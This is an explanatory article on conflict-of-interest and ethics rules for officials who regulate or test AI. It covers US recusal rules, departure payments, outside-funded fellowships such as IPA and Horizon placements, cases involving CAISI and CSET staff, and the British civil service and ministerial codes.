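The Office of Government Ethics lists five kinds of covered relationship:

- anyone with whom the official has or seeks a business or financial relationship, apart from routine consumer purchases
- members of the official's household, and relatives to whom the official is close
- anyone for whom the official's spouse, parent or child works or is seeking to work
- anyone for whom the official worked in the past year, including as a director, consultant or contractor
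- an organisation, other than a political party, in which the official is an active participant

Two weeks of paid contract work for a chatbot's maker creates a covered relationship with that company for a year, but subscribing to the chatbot does not. The rule also applies when a matter with specific parties would affect the finances of someone in the official's household. It therefore applies to an official whose unmarried partner lives with them and owns lab shares, a case section 208 does not cover.

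A former employer can count as a party to a matter even if it is not the main one. In one of OGE's examples, an engineer who resigned as vice president of an electronics company to join the Federal Aviation Administration should stay out of a contract on which the company is only a subcontractor. Someone who has just left an AI lab should therefore be wary of working on a cloud computing contract through which another firm supplies the lab's models.

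Not every covered relationship disqualifies an official, because the test is whether a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts would question the official's impartiality. OGE gives the example of a defence employee who tests a contractor's avionics and whose adult child takes a job in the contractor's human resources division. The employee can keep testing the avionics because the child's work is unrelated to them.

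Another defence employee is testing a jet engine made by a division that the employee's lifelong best friend runs. Friendship is not on the list, but under a catch-all provision, officials should use the same procedure when other circumstances raise doubts. This could matter a good deal in AI, where a researcher may have close friends at several labs.

### Active participation

Officials are active participants in an organisation if, for example, they hold office in it, chair a committee, speak for it or help direct its activities. Spending significant time promoting its programmes, including by coordinating fundraising, also points to active participation. Paying dues, donating and asking others to donate do not count by themselves. In OGE's example, a tax official chairs the annual fundraising drive of a group restoring a Victorian railway station, and so should not help decide whether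 the group is exempt from tax.

An official who spends most weekends running an AI safety nonprofit's training course has a covered relationship with the nonprofit, but one who only donates $50,000 a year to it does not. Donors are not responsible for how an organisation performs, and a rule that counted dues would cover every official who belongs to a professional society. The catch-all provision could still apply to a very large donor, but not to an official who merely agrees with the nonprofit about AI, because a note to the rule protects officials' political, religious and moral views.

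A covered relationship based on active participation in an organization, such as volunteering on a nonprofit's committee, ends as soon as the participation does. One based on a job or directorship, even an unpaid directorship, lasts for a year after the person leaves.

### The ethics officer's decision

Suppose Dana left an AI lab eight months ago, owns no shares in it, and now works at the US testing centre. Her manager wants her to help test the lab's new model. An ethics officer can authorise this after deciding that the government's need for her help outweighs the doubts her involvement might raise about the agency's work. The rule lists six factors the officer may consider.

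| Factor | How it might apply to Dana |
|---|---|
| The nature of the relationship | She was a staff researcher, not a founder or executive |
| The financial effect on the former employer | Small if the test is voluntary and confidential, large if a contract depends on it |
| Her role and discretion | Considerable if she chooses the tests and judges the results, slight if she runs a fixed set |
| The sensitivity of the matter | High if other agencies will rely on the result |
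| The difficulty of giving the work to someone else | Considerable if few colleagues can break a model's safeguards |
| Possible changes to her duties | A colleague could check her results and write the report |

OGE's closest example is a new Securities and Exchange Commission employee who recently worked for a brokerage. The ethics officer might let the employee review one of the brokerage's routine filings but not investigate the brokerage for insider trading. By that reasoning, Dana could probably run standard tests under supervision but should not decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

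The officer may not consider Dana's reputation for honesty. That seems sensible, because otherwise every refusal would look like an accusation.

Authorisations leave less of a record than section 208 waivers. The officer has to put an authorisation in writing only if the employee asks, and the rule does not require anyone to send OGE a copy. An employee with an authorisation cannot later withdraw from the matter over the same appearance problem. An authorisation also cannot override section 208, so it would not let Dana take part if she still owned lab shares.

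Without an authorisation, Dana may not take part in matters involving the lab until one year after she resigned from it. The year does not restart when she joins the government, so she has four months left. Labs release new models every few months, so by the time the restriction ends Dana would probably not be testing her own work, but she would still be in touch with her former colleagues.

### Departure payments and early vesting

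Officials whose former employer gave them something extra because they were joining the government face a longer recusal. For two years after receiving this "covered payment", they must stay out of matters in which that employer is a party, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *§ 2635.501*. Emil Michael's promise to avoid any company that extended his stock options follows the same rule.

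A covered payment is cash, shares or anything else worth more than $10,000 that an employer decided to pay after learning that the person was a candidate for a government job or had accepted one. Payments under an ordinary compensation programme do not count. Regulators used to call a covered payment an "extraordinary payment". The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) covered only payments that people received before entering government, but it now covers later ones too.

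Any written company policy used to count as an ordinary programme, even if it benefited only people leaving for government. The Office of Government Ethics noticed that such policies were becoming more common, and its *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees* (2024) closed this loophole. Since August 2024, a written policy has not counted if it treats people entering government more favourably than others.

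| What a lab does for a researcher joining the government | Two-year recusal? |
|---|---|
| Pays out equity that has already vested, but earlier than planned | No |
| Vests stock early under a written policy for everyone who leaves after four years | No |
| Vests stock early under a written policy for people entering government | Yes |
| Votes a one-off $50,000 departure grant after hearing about the new job | Yes |

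Suppose a lab learns in February 2026 that a researcher is joining the testing centre. The researcher resigns on 1 March, and on 15 March the lab vests $400,000 of stock early as a favour. The ordinary one-year recusal would end on 1 March 2027, but the early vesting extends it to 15 March 2028. The ethics officer cannot shorten it by weighing the six factors. Only the agency head, or someone with that authority, can waive it, and only by finding the payment too small to make a reasonable person doubt the researcher's impartiality, which would be hard to argue for $400,000.

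Early vesting is most tempting for people who leave shortly before their stock vests. Jacob Coxon told Axios in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic over AI safety two months before any of his equity vested. Someone leaving for a government job at that point might wait two months or ask the lab to vest the shares early.

One agency objected that the 2024 change would slow recruitment. OGE replied that it had no indication of this, and that the rule restricts what people do once they are in government, not whether they can join. OGE has the better argument, since a lab that is generous only to future officials gives the public good reason to doubt those officials. But losing an expert on one lab for two years is a serious problem for a testing centre that deals with only a few labs.

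### Ethics pledges

Several presidents have asked their appointees to accept stricter limits by signing an ethics pledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021) traces the history of these pledges. President Biden's pledge required political appointees to stay out of matters involving specific parties if one of the parties had been their employer or client in the two years before their appointment. The recusal lasted two years from the date of appointment, according to the Department of the Interior's *Summary of Ethics Pledge for Political Appointees Executive Order No. 13989*. It also covered meetings and other communications with the former employer about official business, except for some discussions of general policy.

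Counting the recusal period from the date of appointment made a large difference. Suppose someone left a lab on 1 June 2025 and became a political appointee on 1 February 2026. The recusal would end on 1 June 2026 under the ordinary rule, but would have lasted until 1 February 2028 under Biden's pledge. The pledge would not have affected Dana if she were a career employee.

Trump rescinded Biden's pledge on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to Sludge's *Revolving Door* (2026). His own first-term pledge had barred appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years, but he revoked it hours before leaving office in 2021 and did not revive it when he returned. As of July 2026, no presidential ethics pledge was in force. A lab executive who joins the administration is therefore subject to the ordinary one-year recusal, unless a covered payment or a personal ethics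 agreement extends it.

### Two officials and three tasks

Ben, the political appointee, left an AI safety nonprofit ten months ago. To compare his position with Dana's, suppose their agency has to test a model from Dana's former lab, decide whether to give Ben's former nonprofit a grant, and draft a safety standard for all frontier AI developers.

Dana needs an authorisation to help with the test because the lab is a party to it. Ben does not need one, even if his old nonprofit has criticised the lab for years, because the nonprofit has no part in the test. If Ben himself had led a public campaign against the lab, he would have reason to consult the ethics officer under the catch-all provision.

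Dana can work on the grant as long as her old lab is not involved, but Ben must stay out for two more months unless the ethics officer authorises him to take part. Without that authorisation, he cannot score the other applicants either. OGE applies the same reasoning to an official who is trying to buy a restaurant from a property developer that is bidding to lease offices to the official's agency. The official should not evaluate the developer's bid or a competitor's.

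Both can ordinarily help draft the standard from their first day because it does not involve specific parties. OGE's example is a former employee of a coal mine operator who joins the Department of the Interior after receiving a covered payment. For two years, the employee may not help decide how the company must restore a particular mining site, but may help draft a land restoration law that applies to every coal mine in the country.

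This makes sense for coal, where a law covers many companies and no single company can expect the law to fit its needs. A standard for frontier developers might cover only a handful. If Dana drafted it, she could require the testing method her old lab already uses, and its competitors would have to change theirs. She might do this just because she knows the method, not to help the lab. The standard could easily be worth more to the lab than a favourable result on one test, but the rule is much stricter about the test.

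The rule may still apply to such work. When OGE revised the rule in 2024, it confirmed that the catch-all provision could cover matters without specific parties, but it declined a request from a member of the public to add an example. Dana's manager can also give the drafting to someone else for the sake of appearances, even if the rule does not require it.

There are good reasons not to go further and ban recent lab employees from drafting standards. The government often hires them because they know which tests work and which are easy to cheat. Several people usually review a draft, including some from rival companies. A reasonable compromise would be to let Dana explain how the labs run their tests, while someone without her history chooses between methods that favour different labs.

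### Collin Burns and the testing centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, to lead the testing centre, then called CAISI. The department replaced him with Chris Fall within days.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Fall. An earlier version of the story described Burns as leaving the centre. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that Burns was "ousted just four days into his tenure", which is consistent with Straight Arrow News' account. Both accounts could be true if Burns had taken over informally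 while still completing his paperwork.

The difference has some legal importance because the impartiality rule applies to government employees. If Burns had not yet become one, he had no duty to recuse himself.

If Burns had started at the centre, the rule would have barred him from matters in which Anthropic was a party for a year after he resigned from the company, unless an ethics officer authorised him to take part. At least one such matter probably existed already. On 14 April, Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the centre was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, though Reuters could not immediately confirm it. A deputy could have supervised that test while Burns ran the rest of the centre.

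Neither Mitchell nor Khanna addressed whether he still owned Anthropic shares. If he did, his recusal would have been much wider, because Section 208 would have barred him from working on standards for frontier developers, as well as on Anthropic's own models, unless he obtained a waiver. He could also have sold the shares and kept his job. If he had already sold them, only the impartiality rule would have applied, and he could have worked on the standards. Neither rule makes past employment grounds for dismissal.

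The administration therefore chose to replace Burns, as it is generally free to do with such a post. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to Khanna, many people believed the reason was the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and public reporting indicated that the White House had forced Burns out. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but the timing supports this explanation, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic only two months earlier.

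One could defend the decision on practical grounds, since a director who cannot supervise the testing of one of the most important models is less useful, but the department knew where Burns had worked when it chose him. His replacement, Chris Fall, had recently spent nearly four years at the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The rule would have applied to MITRE too if he had left within the past year. But MITRE does not compete to build frontier models, so Fall would have had less of the centre's core work to avoid.

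### Looking for a job at a lab while in office

The rules are stricter about an official's next employer than about the last one. Section 208 covers any organisation with which an official is negotiating for a job, so the official must not work on general rules that would directly affect the organisation, or on its contracts and tests. An official who left a lab eight months ago may draft a standard for frontier developers, but must stop if she starts negotiating to go back. According to FindLaw's copy of the regulations, the ethics officer cannot authorise her to continue under the impartiality rule, because she would need a section 208 waiver or exemption.

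A separate part of the regulations covers earlier stages of the job search. An official who sends a lab an unsolicited CV must stay out of matters affecting the lab's finances until the lab rejects the official or two months pass without any sign of interest. Posting a CV online for any employer to see does not trigger recusal. If a recruiter is searching on the official's behalf, the recusal begins only when the official learns which employer the recruiter has approached.

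Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), officials who file public disclosure forms must also report job negotiations in writing within three business days, and submit a recusal notice if there is a conflict or the appearance of one. The deadline creates a dated record that investigators can compare with the official's work, but the rule depends on the official to report the first serious conversation honestly.

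Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments", according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). These rules applied to her job discussions with Anthropic only if they began before she left government, in which case she would have had to stay out of the institute's dealings with the company. Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that they began that early.

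Fortune counted Kelly among several former Biden officials whom Anthropic had hired. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project began publishing *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), a list of such moves across the industry. Trump could ban federal employees from later working for companies they had regulated, but PolitiFact found in February 2026 that he had not done so.

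A ban on officials joining AI labs after they leave government would address favouritism that recusal cannot prevent. Officials must recuse themselves only once they start looking for work at a lab, but they may have hoped for a job there for years and may already have made decisions in its favour. But a ban would also make government jobs less attractive to AI researchers, most of whom would expect to return to the industry.

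## Government posts and fellowships paid for by safety philanthropy

Some AI specialists work in a federal agency or congressional office on loan from a university or nonprofit, which keeps them on its payroll, sometimes with money from a safety funder. It would be a crime for an ordinary federal employee to accept such a salary.

### The ban on outside pay

Section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids executive-branch employees to accept a salary for their government work, or any addition to it, from anyone except the federal government. The payer commits an offence too. Suppose an agency can offer an AI engineer $150,000 a year, and a philanthropist who wants the engineer to take the job offers another $100,000. If the engineer accepted the philanthropist's money, both of them would break the law, even if the philanthropist asked for nothing in return. The penalties are the same as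 for section 208.

The ban covers only pay for government work, so it does not stop an official from collecting royalties on an old textbook. It also applies only to people who are already in government. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the leading case according to OpenJurist's *Salary of Government officials and employees payable only by United States*, the Supreme Court held that the ban did not cover lump sums Boeing had paid to five employees before they took government jobs. The two-year recusal for covered payments now applies to some such payments.

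Section 209 has several exceptions:

- Special government employees and unpaid officials can accept outside pay for their government work.
- Officials can stay in a former employer's pension, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan.
- State, county and city governments can contribute to a federal salary.
- Companies can keep paying staff whom they lend to agencies under a separate exchange programme.
- Employers can make up the lost wages of reservists called to active duty under certain laws.

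None of these lets a foundation simply pay the salary of a full-time official. The main legal way for a specialist on a nonprofit's payroll to work in government is an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970.

### How IPA assignments work

State and local governments, universities, tribal governments and federally funded research centres can all lend staff to federal agencies under the Act. Other nonprofits can take part if an agency certifies them, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, bylaws, proof of tax status and a description of how its work relates to public management. These papers would not normally show who funds the nonprofit. Certification is permanent, and other agencies can rely on it.

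An assignee must have held a career position at the home organisation for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. Assignees can lead projects and hand out work, but they cannot rate or discipline federal staff.

Someone on assignment is either an appointee, who joins the federal payroll for the period, or a detailee, who stays on the home organisation's payroll. The agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost of a detailee. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should bear the larger share, unless it can't afford to. If a nonprofit bears the whole cost, either the agency is short of money or the two sides think the nonprofit is getting most of the benefit. An ethics officer should consider the second possibility.

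Appointees are federal employees for nearly all purposes. Detailees count as federal employees under certain laws listed in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, including sections 208 and 209 and the financial disclosure law. Including section 209 looks contradictory, because it bans outside pay and detailees are expected to receive such pay under the IPA. The natural reading is that the IPA authorises the home employer's ordinary salary, while section 209 still bars extra money from anyone else. On that reading, a foundation may fund the think tank that pays a detailee but may not pay the detailee a bonus.

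### From the donor to the official

Suppose Carla works for a think tank that has lent her to a federal agency. The think tank still pays her, and $8 million of its $10 million annual budget comes from a foundation funded by a couple with a technology fortune. Section 208 treats the think tank's financial interests as Carla's because she is still its employee, but it does not treat the foundation's or the couple's interests as hers.

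Carla therefore cannot help decide whether the think tank receives a federal grant. But she can help draft a testing standard that the foundation has wanted for years, even if the standard would raise the value of the couple's shares in an AI company.

Her employer's next grant is a harder problem, but under OGE's definitions the link is probably too speculative to disqualify her. Section 208 requires a direct and predictable financial effect. The think tank might receive another $8 million if the standard pleases the foundation, but the foundation would still have to decide to make the grant, and it might have many other reasons to renew or end the funding.

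Carla would have to recuse herself from the decision if the grant agreement promised the think tank a further $2 million once the agency adopted the standard, because the decision would then trigger the payment. She would also have to recuse herself from negotiations over a joint research programme that the foundation would fund and the think tank would carry out.

A decision on whether to revoke the foundation's tax exemption is a less clear case. Revocation would leave the foundation with less to give away, which would put a think tank that relies on it for 80 percent of its budget at serious risk of losing funding, although the foundation could cut other grantees first. I expect a careful ethics officer would keep Carla out of that decision.

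Under the impartiality rule, Carla has a covered relationship with the think tank but not with the foundation, because the rule's list of covered relationships doesn't include an employer's donors. If the foundation itself were a party to a matter, the rule's catch-all provision could apply, because her salary depends on the foundation's money.

Extending conflict rules from an assignee's employer to the employer's donors would be impractical for a large university, because nobody could check the assignee's work against the investments of thousands of donors. This is much less of a problem for a nonprofit with one dominant donor, whose name everyone on the staff knows.

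### Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan

The AI safety funder Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

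CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. The newspaper obtained government documents showing that he used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, to help develop the administration's AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

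The reimbursement meant that taxpayers ultimately paid for Buchanan's work, which weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy bought a White House post. Buchanan was still tied to the funder, because he still had a job at Georgetown and the centre he had come from depended on Open Philanthropy.

Under section 208, Georgetown's financial interests counted as Buchanan's own. He would have had to stay out of decisions about any federal grant to the university, even one unrelated to AI. But an OGE exemption lets people on leave from a university work on general rules that affect it no differently from other universities.

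Matheny's part in the hiring raises a separate problem. An IPA assignment requires a written agreement between the agency and the home organisation, and this one sent federal money to Georgetown, so it was a matter involving specific parties. If Matheny had left Georgetown less than a year earlier, he had a covered relationship with it and might have needed an authorisation to help arrange the agreement. It is unclear from the newspaper's account whether he needed or had one.

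Buchanan told the newspaper that he had obeyed the law and ethics rules throughout, and that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts.

### Whether the chip controls served Moskovitz's investment

The case attracted attention partly because Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Semafor, a news site, called him "one of the key architects" of the policy. Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 urging it to keep the controls.

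Moskovitz had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and the export controls plausibly helped the company. Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips are weaker competitors, and the controls may leave more chips for American buyers.

The timing fits less well. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic first raised money, so it cannot have done so to protect the investment in Anthropic. Anthropic had not yet released a product when the government imposed the main controls in October 2022. The company's letter, sent more than two years later, shows that it supported the policy, but not that the company or its investors had shaped it.

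OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also gained from the obstacles to Chinese rivals. The controls had a well-known national security purpose, to limit China's military use of AI, which appealed to people with no connection to Moskovitz.

Proving that the policy was meant to serve the investment would require evidence of influence, such as a message from Moskovitz or his staff, or a change in Buchanan's position after such a message. No such evidence has emerged. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, which is a more convincing explanation here. Philanthropy helped a group of researchers build careers and expertise, and some of them later had the chance to act on views they already held. Whether a shared belief should count as a conflict of interest is a separate question from whether anyone profited.

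Even if the controls had clearly enriched Moskovitz, that alone would not have meant Buchanan violated section 208, because Moskovitz was two steps further removed from him than Georgetown was.

In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This addresses the criticism that he would personally profit from policies that help Anthropic, but it may tie the charity's grantees more closely to the company. If the charity spends the proceeds on AI safety nonprofits, a rise in Anthropic's value means more money for organisations that lend staff to the government. Selling the shares and investing the proceeds in a broad index fund would break that link.

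### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission about AI staff funded from outside government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required more than 100 actions. The White House said that agencies had hired 150 people for AI roles and had completed every action due within 180 days. Cruz suspected that, with so few hires, agencies had relied on people assigned under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) for some of the work.

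His letter to the Transportation Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), repeated critics' concerns that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". It cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments. It did not mention Buchanan or CSET.

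The hiring figures are weak evidence because, as Cruz acknowledges in the letter, agencies could also have given the work to existing employees. He went on to conclude that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, and the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, referred to agencies hiring "Big Tech AI employees" through the IPA. But companies cannot send staff under the IPA. A billionaire who made his money at Facebook and funds a nonprofit has a different kind of influence, and such funders often want tighter rules than the companies do.

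Technology executives had previously helped to fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the IPA, according to Axios. Cruz cited the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Politico reported that Schmidt's money supported associates at the White House science office.

Cruz's strongest criticism was about secrecy. Agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to OPM, and GAO, the congressional auditor, found in 2022 that OPM did not know how often the government used them. Cruz asked each agency for a list of its assignees, their duties and their written agreements. Routinely publishing the agreements would be an easy reform. OPM already expects them to state the assignee's job, the goals of the assignment, who pays and which conflict laws apply, so an agency would mainly need to remove personal details and add the home organisation's largest donors.

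### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them in policy and pays them while they work for a government office or think tank. Unlike CSET, a research centre that lent one of its staff to the White House, Horizon exists to place people in these jobs. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its first class in 2022.

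Politico drew attention to the programme in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune column about the report, describes more than a dozen fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy was funding. They worked for three senators leading on AI legislation with majority leader Chuck Schumer, for Senator Richard Blumenthal, for two congressional committees, and for the Defense, State and Homeland Security Departments. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington toward long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain AI companies sooner.

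Remco Zwetsloot, director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, answered some of these criticisms a month later in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon took no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts chose the work, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than AI companies pay. Horizon also promises in its recruitment notice, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), that the host organisation fully supervises and directs each fellow's work.

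These safeguards work reasonably well against a donor who wants to give orders, but less well against one who is content to influence who gets hired. A philanthropist convinced that AI is dangerous doesn't need to tell fellows what to write if the programme tends to attract people who already agree. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and apocalyptic predictions about AI, but people also decide whether to apply partly on the basis of their own views.

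Horizon's finances are another reason for doubt. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon did have other early supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and Zwetsloot said it needed to raise money from a wide range of sources.

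By late 2025 the programme had supporters in both parties. The same article listed nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with posts at the White House and the Defense and Commerce Departments. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked to support export controls, and another had studied them at the Commerce bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

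Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO said that the AI industry was inserting staff into Congress who might write its rules, and called this "a conflict of interest". Legally, it would be one only if the fellow, or someone whose interests the law treats as the fellow's, stood to gain. Horizon's own finances hardly depend on export controls. Stretton's objection is stronger as a criticism of the law, which covers the organisation that pays the fellow but not that organisation's main supporter.

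The fellowship kept growing in 2026. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advertisement that it had made more than 80 placements since 2022 and that another 35 fellows, its largest class, would follow that year. The institute then recruited for a class that will start work in 2027.

IPA assignees to the executive branch need 90 days in a career position with their home employer, but Horizon begins paying fellows a full-time salary when their placement starts. This does not necessarily break the rules, because an agency can use other hiring authorities and a fellow may have another home employer. The written agreement for each post would show how the agency handled the 90-day requirement.

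### Fellows in Congress

The IPA provides for assignments to a "Federal agency", a term that does not easily describe a senator's personal office, though news reports often cite the Act as the law that allows outside-funded fellows on Capitol Hill. Sections 208 and 209 do not cover congressional staff, so Congress relies on its own rules.

Under the Senate's standing rules, anyone who works full-time in a Senate office on outside pay for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The code forbids staff to use their position to advance legislation if a principal purpose is to benefit only themselves, their family or a limited class to which they belong. This ban is much narrower than section 208. A bill to license frontier AI models has an obvious public purpose, so a fellow with shares in a lab could probably help draft it. The House also allows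 outside-funded fellows, on conditions its committees set.

Blumenthal's fellow came straight from OpenAI while Blumenthal was working on plans to license AI companies. Because the fellow worked in the Senate, two rules that cover executive agencies did not apply. In an agency, the fellow would have had to stay out, for a year, of matters in which OpenAI was a party, and any OpenAI shares would have raised a section 208 problem with work on the licensing plans.

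Outside funders also pay for congressional fellowships in fields other than AI safety. *From Fellows to Staffers* (TechCongress, 2025) reports that the TechCongress fellowship, which covers privacy, cybersecurity and other technology policy, had placed 130 fellows on Capitol Hill. Thirty of them had become full-time congressional staff, and five more were about to. Congress has few technical experts, and banning such fellows would leave offices more dependent on information from company lobbyists. Requiring members to publish each fellow's main funders and recent employers seems better than a ban.

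### Staff on company payrolls

Companies can also lend employees to agencies and keep paying them, under the exchange programme that section 209 exempts. The programme's statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Assignment of employees from private sector organizations*, applies section 208 to these employees, so the company's financial interests count as theirs.

The Army's Detachment 201 is a more prominent example. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve to advise it on technology. They came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Reserve officers generally count as special government employees while on active duty solely for training, so section 209 does not stop a company from paying them during that time, although section 208 still applies.

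| Post | Who pays | Outside interests that count under section 208 |
|---|---|---|
| IPA detailee from a nonprofit | The nonprofit, with or without federal reimbursement | The nonprofit's, but not its donors' |
| Congressional fellow | Usually the fellowship programme | None, because section 208 does not apply |
| Company employee on an exchange | The company can keep paying | The company's |
| Part-time reservist in Detachment 201 | The Army for reserve duty, the company for the civilian job | The company's |

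The table leaves out the official's own investments, which count in every row except the second.

Section 208 is therefore stricter with an executive from an AI company than with a fellow whose salary comes indirectly from one of the company's investors. If the Army considers buying OpenAI's models, an officer who works for OpenAI has to stay out of the decision. An IPA detailee could work on the purchase even if the main donor to their nonprofit owned a large stake in OpenAI. The executive's temptation is more obvious, since the contract would benefit their employer and probably raise the value of their shares. But a detailee who hopes to return to a nonprofit with one large donor may also consider that donor's wishes, and section 208 does not require anyone to ask who the donor is.

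## The British rules for civil servants, advisers and board chairs

Britain has no equivalent of section 208. Officials who own AI shares must follow a code of conduct, and those with complicated finances often also make an agreement with their department's Permanent Secretary. Officials can lose their jobs for breaking a code, but doing so is a crime only in serious cases.

### Which code applies to whom

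| Post | Main rules | Who handles a conflict | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant, such as an engineer at the AI Security Institute (AISI) | Civil Service Code and Civil Service Management Code | The department | Discipline, up to dismissal |
| Special adviser, a minister's political aide | Parts of the Civil Service Code, and a separate special advisers' code | The Permanent Secretary | Dismissal |
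| Minister | Ministerial Code | The minister, on advice | Dismissal by the Prime Minister |
| Outside expert in a public post, such as AISI's chair | Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, and the terms of appointment | The Permanent Secretary | Loss of the post |

The Civil Service Code requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, it forms part of a civil servant's terms of employment, so a department can discipline someone who breaks it. Section 4.3 of the Management Code sets more detailed standards, which departments write into their staff handbooks, according to the UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* (2024). This guidance requires "immediate steps" to remedy any actual conflict of interest.

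Special advisers count as temporary civil servants. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) exempts them from the requirements to be impartial and objective but still requires integrity and honesty. An adviser can therefore be openly partisan about AI policy, but cannot use the post to help a company in which they own shares. Advisers declare their interests to the Permanent Secretary, who treats the personal information as confidential (Cabinet Office, 2022).

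The Prime Minister is responsible for the Ministerial Code and decides whether a minister who breaks it stays in office. Ministers must avoid apparent conflicts as well as actual ones. Each minister decides what action this requires, with advice from the Permanent Secretary and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and the UK government publishes a list of ministers' interests. The cabinet minister Darren Jones told MPs that ministers who leave office after a serious breach are also expected to give up their severance pay, according to Westminster Brief's *Ministerial Code*.

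### What British law makes a crime

In 1998 a minister told Parliament that civil servants must not be involved in any decision "which could affect the value of their private investments" (Hansard, 1998). Read literally, this is stricter than section 208. It has no exemptions for small shareholdings or broad policy, and the effect on the investment does not have to be direct or predictable. Applying it literally would be unworkable, so managers have to use their judgement. A manager can let an engineer with £500 of shares in an AI lab test that lab's model without a formal waiver, and the public will probably never hear about it.

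The bigger difference between the British and American rules is the penalty for breaking them. Suppose an American official and a British one each own £50,000 of unlisted shares in a lab, tell nobody, and help choose the winner of a contract the lab is bidding for. The American has committed a crime, even if they judged the bids fairly and the lab lost. The British official has broken the Civil Service Code and could be dismissed, but a prosecutor would need evidence of something worse, such as fraud, bribery or misconduct in public office.

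Misconduct in public office is a centuries-old offence that judges developed without a statute. It carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, according to LexisNexis (2026). The prosecution must show wilful misconduct serious enough to abuse the public's trust, and failing to declare some shares would rarely meet that test. Prosecutors have mostly used the offence against junior police and prison officers for sexual offences. Only 2 percent of the convictions researchers could identify involved senior office holders, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Spotlight welcomes duty of candour*.

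The UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* would abolish this offence in England and Wales and create two new ones. Clause 13 would make it a crime to use a public office to obtain a benefit, for oneself or someone else, if the person knows or ought to know that doing so is seriously improper. The maximum sentence would be ten years. Jurors deciding whether an act was seriously improper would have to consider how far it involved a conflict of interest. A conflict would help to prove the offence, but acting despite one would still not be a crime in itself, whereas it is under section 208.

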